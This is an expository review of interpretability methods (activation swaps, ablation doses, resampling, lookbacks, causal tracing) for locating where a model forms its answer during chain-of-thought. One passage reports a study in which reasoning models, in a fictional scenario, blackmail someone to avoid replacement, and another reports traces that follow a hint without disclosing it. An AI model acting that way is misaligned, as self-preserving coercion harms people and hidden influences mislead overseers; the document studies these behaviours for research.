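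That doesn't mean the model did the sum at token 14. Swapping the activation at token 11 in an early layer would probably work too, because it would in effect turn "25" into "15". Successful swaps therefore show which activations carry information from the numbers in the question to the answer, but the researcher still has to work out where among them the model did the sum. A swap can also change the next few words without changing the answer, as Han and colleagues' swap did.

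A narrower swap changes only the component along one direction w, such as the direction a probe uses to tell C from B. If w has length 1 and x′ₜ is the activation from the other run, then

> swap: new xₜ = xₜ + (w · x′ₜ − w · xₜ) w
>
> removal: new xₜ = xₜ − (w · xₜ) w

Removing a direction often isn't neutral between the possible answers. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) treats every such change as a dose on a scale where +1 is the normal value for the current answer, −1 is the normal value for the alternative, and 0 is halfway between. Suppose w · x is 5 in traces that end on C and 3 in traces that end on B. Removing the direction sets w · x to 0, a dose of −4, far beyond the normal value for B. The answer might then flip because the researcher has added a strong signal for B. Setting w · x to 4 would remove the difference between the two answers without favouring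 either.

Researchers block attention to a position, as in the panel-letter task described earlier, by setting later tokens' attention weights on that position to zero. If the answer changes, it depended on information passed directly from that position to later tokens.

Resampling changes the text rather than the activations. The researcher cuts the trace just before a sentence, lets the model continue many times, and compares the answers with those from continuations that keep the sentence. The continuations depend only on the text so far and on chance, so this works much like a randomised experiment. It can show that a sentence affects the answer, but it doesn't identify the activations involved.

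### Arithmetic with known intermediate values

*LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT* (Kudo, Aoki and colleagues, 2026) combines a map of probe accuracy with swaps, using problems simple enough that every intermediate value is known, such as "A=1+B, B=2+3; A=?". After three worked examples, the models write their working in a fixed format. They copy out the two equations, state that B=5, repeat the equation for A, replace B to get A=1+5, and finish with A=6.

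Every problem of a given type has the same layout, so each position has the same role in all of them. This let the researchers train a separate linear probe for each combination of position, layer and variable. They trained each probe on 10,000 problems and tested it on 2,000 others, which shared no sums with the training problems. They defined the onset of a value as the first position where the best layer's probe was more than 90% accurate.

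The table gives results for Qwen2.5-7B on two harder types of problem. In one, the question includes a sum, C, that the model doesn't need. In the other, the model has to work out C, then B, then A.

| Problem | Value | Best accuracy in the question | Best accuracy in the trace | Onset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One unneeded sum | B | 47.7% | 100% | In "B=5" |
| One unneeded sum | A | 17.2% | 100% | In "A=6" |
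| One unneeded sum | C (unneeded) | 43.7% | 23.7% | None |
| Three steps | C | 50.6% | 100% | In "C=3" |
| Three steps | B | 22.6% | 100% | In "B=5" |
| Three steps | A | 18.1% | 100% | In "A=6" |

Every value that the model needed and had to calculate became readable in the equation that states it. The simpler problem above gave the same pattern in all nine models tested, which had 3 to 34 billion parameters. Before the trace, probes for A had exactly 17.8% accuracy on five of the nine models, which is probably what a probe gets by always guessing the most common digit. So there is no sign that these models had the final answer before they started writing.

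The evidence about one-step sums is less clear. Probes could read B from the question about half the time, so a 90% threshold misses a substantial early signal, but they could read the unneeded C almost as well. Either the model partly works out any sum it reads, or the probes do some of the arithmetic themselves. Probe accuracy for the two values diverges only in the trace, where B becomes perfectly readable and C becomes harder to read. Kudo and colleagues suggest that the model doesn't work out values it won't need.

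The objection about imminent mentions also applies to the exact onset. In Qwen2.5-7B's traces for the simpler problem, the probe for B passes 90% at position 16, where the activation has to produce the digit 5 that appears at position 17. If the model had worked out B earlier in a form the probes couldn't read, the measured onset would still be at position 16.

### What the swaps changed

Kudo and colleagues then ran Qwen2.5-7B on pairs of problems with the same layout but different numbers. They swapped all the activations for one equation across four layers at a time, and counted the swap as successful when the model gave the value from the other problem. They kept the rest of the written text fixed and let the model generate only the digit being tested.

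Swaps within the trace often changed the final answer, but swaps within the question had little effect. When the model was about to write the 5 in "B=5", swapping the preceding equation, "B=2+3", changed the digit. Swapping the same equation in the question did almost nothing, although probes could read B there half the time. In general, a swap had an effect only if it covered the equation being written, or the most recent equation that stated the numbers or the value the model needed next.

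This is good evidence that, once the trace exists, the model calculates its answer from the trace rather than looking up one it stored while reading the question. It also shows why the partial signal for B in the question shouldn't count as the source of the model's B.

But keeping the text fixed limits the conclusion. The trace copies "2+3" from the question, so after a swap in the question the model can still read the original numbers in the trace. The experiment therefore tests what the answer depends on given the text. It can't detect an early leaning that acts by changing what the model writes, a possibility Kudo and colleagues explicitly leave out of their study.

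The swaps also can't show at which token the model calculates the sum. Each swap replaces the activations for a whole equation, including those for the digits 2 and 3. This may change the numbers being added or a sum the model has already calculated, and either would change the 5. Swapping single tokens other than the digits would help to distinguish these possibilities.

### A pointer at one token and the answer at another

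Even a perfect set of swaps may not identify a single position, because a model can split an answer across several. *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) found this using short stories about what characters believe. Suppose Bob fills a bottle with beer, Carla fills a cup with coffee, and neither can see what the other does. The model has to say what Carla believes is in the cup.

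The study's main model, Llama-3-70B-Instruct, appears to answer in these steps:

1. It labels each character, object and drink as first or second in the story. At the tokens for the characters and objects, these labels are present in layers 20 to 34.
2. It copies the labels for Carla and the cup to the token "coffee", alongside that drink's own label. This token now holds an address, "Carla, cup", and some content, "second drink".
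3. When the question arrives, the last token of the prompt, a colon, receives copies of the labels for Carla and the cup. Attention matches them to the address and fetches "second drink".
4. The colon holds "second drink" in layers 34 to 52. Between layers 52 and 56, attention uses it to fetch the word "coffee".

The researchers call this a lookback. A pointer at a later token matches an address at an earlier one, and attention brings back whatever is stored beside the address.

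The best evidence comes from swapping the activation at the colon. The researchers ran a second story in which Carla and the cup came first and the drinks were new, so that the right answer was "tea", and copied the colon's activation from that run into the original one. Copying it after layer 56 made the model answer "tea" in all 80 stories. Copying it between layers 34 and 52 made the model answer "beer", which is wrong for both stories. A pointer to the first drink would produce this answer, because beer comes first in the original story, but a copy of the word "tea" could not.

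It is hard to say which of these positions holds the answer. The token "coffee" contains the word from the start, but nothing there marks it as the answer, because the model hasn't read the question yet. At layer 40, the colon determines which drink the model will name, but it doesn't contain the name. A probe trained to read the drink from the colon would place the answer at about layer 56, while a probe for "first or second" would place it about 20 layers earlier, and both would be correct about what they measure.

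In a related experiment, Prakash and colleagues added sentences stating whether the characters could see each other, then tried to change the model's answer by swapping in activations from a story where they could. Swapping the activations of the visibility sentence worked in layers 10 to 23, and swapping those of the question and answer tokens worked after layer 31. In layers 24 to 31, neither swap worked alone, but doing both did. The researchers think that a single swap in those layers leaves the pointer and the address mismatched. Testing one position at a time would therefore have missed the information in those eight layers.

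The study examined the beliefs of story characters, not the model's own leaning towards an answer, and the model wrote no reasoning trace. It included only stories for which the model answered correctly. But a model could use a similar lookup in a multiple-choice trace. Near the end of the train example, the model might store a pointer to the third option at token 16 and retrieve the letter C only when it has to write it. The belief would then consist of the pointer and a list of options many tokens away, so the most accurate claim about its position would include both positions.

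### Finding influential sentences without reading activations

Resampling can cover a whole trace without any decoder. In *Thought Anchors* (2025), Bogdan, Macar and colleagues applied it to R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a reasoning model with 14 billion parameters. They chose ten competition mathematics problems that the model solved between 25% and 75% of the time, and took one correct and one incorrect trace for each. The traces averaged 144 sentences. At each sentence, they generated 100 continuations and calculated

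> importance of S = D(answers after a different sentence ‖ answers after S)

Here D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and larger the more they differ. A replacement counts as different only if its meaning is sufficiently unlike that of S. Without this condition, a sentence that the model nearly always writes would seem unimportant just because the replacements repeat it.

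Sentences that set a plan or expressed doubt tended to be the most important by this measure. When the researchers used forced answers instead, sentences that carried out calculations caused the largest changes. The results differ because a calculation often follows from an earlier plan. Once the trace contains a plan to convert a number to decimal, the model will probably do the conversion whichever words it uses, so replacing one line of arithmetic changes little.

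One problem asks how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model first estimates 20, counting four bits for each of the five digits, but the right answer is 19 because the first 6 has a leading zero in binary. During sentences 6 to 12, continuations become less and less likely to end on 19. At sentence 13, the model sets out to convert the number to decimal, and the chance of a correct answer jumps. The model works out 19 only in sentences 34 to 41. Forcing an answer at sentence 13 doesn't show the sentence's importance, because the model can't yet give the right answer.

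Sentence 13 is therefore very important, but the model doesn't compute its answer there. The sentence sets out a plan that makes 19 likely. A perfect decoder of the current answer might still read 20 at that point, while a decoder trained to predict the final answer could learn that this plan usually leads to a correct one. The sentences that do the calculation may score low on importance, even though the model first reaches the answer there.

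Sometimes the deciding event is the random sampling of a token rather than anything in an activation. In a small experiment, a researcher resampled a trace 20 times from each token. In one hand-picked example, the model's success rate rose from about 30% to about 80% when it wrote down a correct anatomical fact, although it had given the first token of that fact only a 14% chance. The activation just before that token held a weak leaning toward the fact, and a random draw turned it into text that the model then relied on. No decoder could have predicted the draw from earlier activations.

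### Sentences that come back

A model can also restate a deleted idea a few sentences later. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) dealt with this by resampling until the idea stayed out of the trace, then measuring the effect on the outcome. It studied four reasoning models in a fictional scenario where the model, acting as an agent, can blackmail someone to avoid being replaced. Statements such as "My survival takes precedence" disappeared after about one to four attempts, and removing them barely changed the outcome (a divergence of 0.001 to 0.003). Sentences that planned the blackmail had a larger effect. Before the researchers controlled for repetition, all kinds of sentence had seemed about equally important.

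They also compared sources for the inserted sentence. Handwritten sentences and sentences taken from other traces had almost no effect. Sentences with a similar meaning had much larger effects when the model itself had generated them from the same preceding text, and some kinds stopped the blackmail entirely. An edit may therefore fail only because the inserted sentence was out of place in the trace and so had little influence on what the model wrote next.

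In another experiment, they tested whether influence comes from one sentence or builds up over many. A model answered multiple-choice questions with a hint, such as a professor's opinion, that favoured a wrong option. From 40 questions where the hint worked, the researchers took traces that ended on the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They then removed the hint from each question, added longer and longer openings of the trace after it, and sampled 100 answers from each point. The share of hinted answers usually rose gradually, without a spike at any one sentence. In these cases, the wrong belief can't be traced to a single sentence, because many slightly biased choices contributed to it.

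### States the model never enters

A swap can create an activation that no ordinary input would produce, and the model's response to it may reveal little about how the model normally works. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) give an example in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Suppose all natural activations lie within a circle of radius 1. Combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre, outside the circle. They also found that several common intervention methods move activations away from their natural distribution in practice.

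This is harmless if the unnatural part doesn't affect later layers, but misleading if the new state activates a pathway that the model doesn't otherwise use and that pathway happens to produce the expected answer.

*Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (Liu and Chen, 2026) tested how easily this happens by planting such pathways in four models with up to 7 billion parameters. The pathways stayed inactive on every test prompt, so the models behaved normally. The paper then used distributed alignment search, which trains a swap by searching for the direction that most reliably changes the output. When the models had to choose between "he" and "she", 81–100% of the trained swap's successes relied mainly on planted pathways, excluding one type of pathway designed to be hard to detect. Measuring how far the new activation was from natural ones didn't reliably identify which successes were misleading.

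The results for unmodified models are more reassuring. When Liu and Chen swapped whole activations, none of the successful swaps depended on later neurons leaving their normal range. The exception was a restricted kind of trained swap in Qwen2.5-7B, for which about 30% of successes on a grammar task looked suspicious. However, the check caught 80–94% of misleading successes when the planted pathway pushed individual neurons out of range, but at most 2.6% when each neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was unusual.

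Liu and Chen only partly answer the objection. Their results favour swapping a whole activation from a real run over searching for a direction that works. But a whole activation also carries everything else about that position, including the next word, so swapping it is safer but less specific. They tested short sentences, and we don't yet know how often the problem arises in long traces.

### Backup routes

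An intervention can also fail because other parts of the model compensate. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reported that disabling one attention layer increased the effect of another. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found such compensation in many later layers of different models, but described it as imperfect and noisy. A researcher who removes a component and sees little change may therefore underestimate its normal role.

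Ahmad and colleagues offer a more specific explanation. In four models judging whether statements were true, one or two neurons carried just over half of the effect on the verdict. The researchers changed these neurons' signal by different doses and measured how much each of 81 later directions contributed to the verdict. For 68 of them, the contribution followed a straight line:

> contribution = baseline + slope × dose

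Of these, 52 had a negative slope. Many normally work against the verdict, and do so less as the main signal weakens. The apparent repair is then a weakening of opposition that was already there, and no new component has to switch on. The relationship was linear only for doses within the normal range. This suggests testing several doses, because deleting a signal gives a single point, which can't show the slope.

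The study concerns components within the model, but positions can be redundant in a similar way. If tokens 15 and 16 both hold C and either is enough, the answer will change only if both are removed. The visibility experiment had the opposite problem, because neither end was enough by itself. So a failed intervention at one position can't rule that position out, but testing pairs of positions can reveal either arrangement.

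Li and colleagues predicted that steps where the answer's probability jumped would be especially important, so cutting the trace just before them would do more harm than cutting it elsewhere, but it didn't. They suggest that the earlier text was already enough for the model to work out the answer again. So a jump in a decoder's output can mark a real change in the model's state even when the model didn't need that step.

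### Changing a fact somewhere other than where it is

Researchers often support a claim about location by changing the model there and showing that its behaviour changes. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) found in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* that this can be poor evidence. They studied 652 facts stored in the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J, such as which country a university is in.

To locate a fact, the researchers used causal tracing, which adds noise to the subject of a sentence so that the model no longer gives the right answer, then restores the original activations in a few layers at one token. The more the right answer's probability recovers, the more information about the fact those activations carry. For each fact, the researchers compared these results with how well they could overwrite the fact by editing a given layer's weights.

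Tracing results and editing success had a slightly negative correlation (−0.13) at the layer that people usually edit, and a correlation near zero at most other layers. The correlation would have been positive if facts were easiest to change where tracing found them. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%. The researchers then designed editing tasks that were more like tracing, but even in the best case tracing explained only about 3% more of the variation.

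Hase and colleagues argue that tracing and editing measure different things, not that tracing is wrong. Tracing shows which activations carry a fact while the model processes a sentence, and editing shows where a change to the weights can override that fact. Since information builds up over many layers, an edit in one layer can override what the others contribute.

Hase and colleagues' result concerns layers and stored facts. For each layer they used the token with the largest tracing effect, so they didn't test whether tracing picks out the right token. The evidence on tokens is slightly more favourable to tracing, because editing works better on average with the last token of the subject, which tracing had singled out, than with other tokens. They note that a fact-by-fact comparison would be stronger evidence.

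The same caution applies to a reasoning trace. If a researcher pushes the activation at token 5 towards B and the model ends on B, the push may have overridden a belief in C that would have formed at token 14. Cox and colleagues steered throughout the trace, which makes this even harder to rule out. To support a claim about token 14, the researcher would need to make the same change at many other positions and show that it works best at token 14. A strong enough push may change the answer from almost any position, so swapping in a state from a real run, at a natural strength, would make the comparison fairer.
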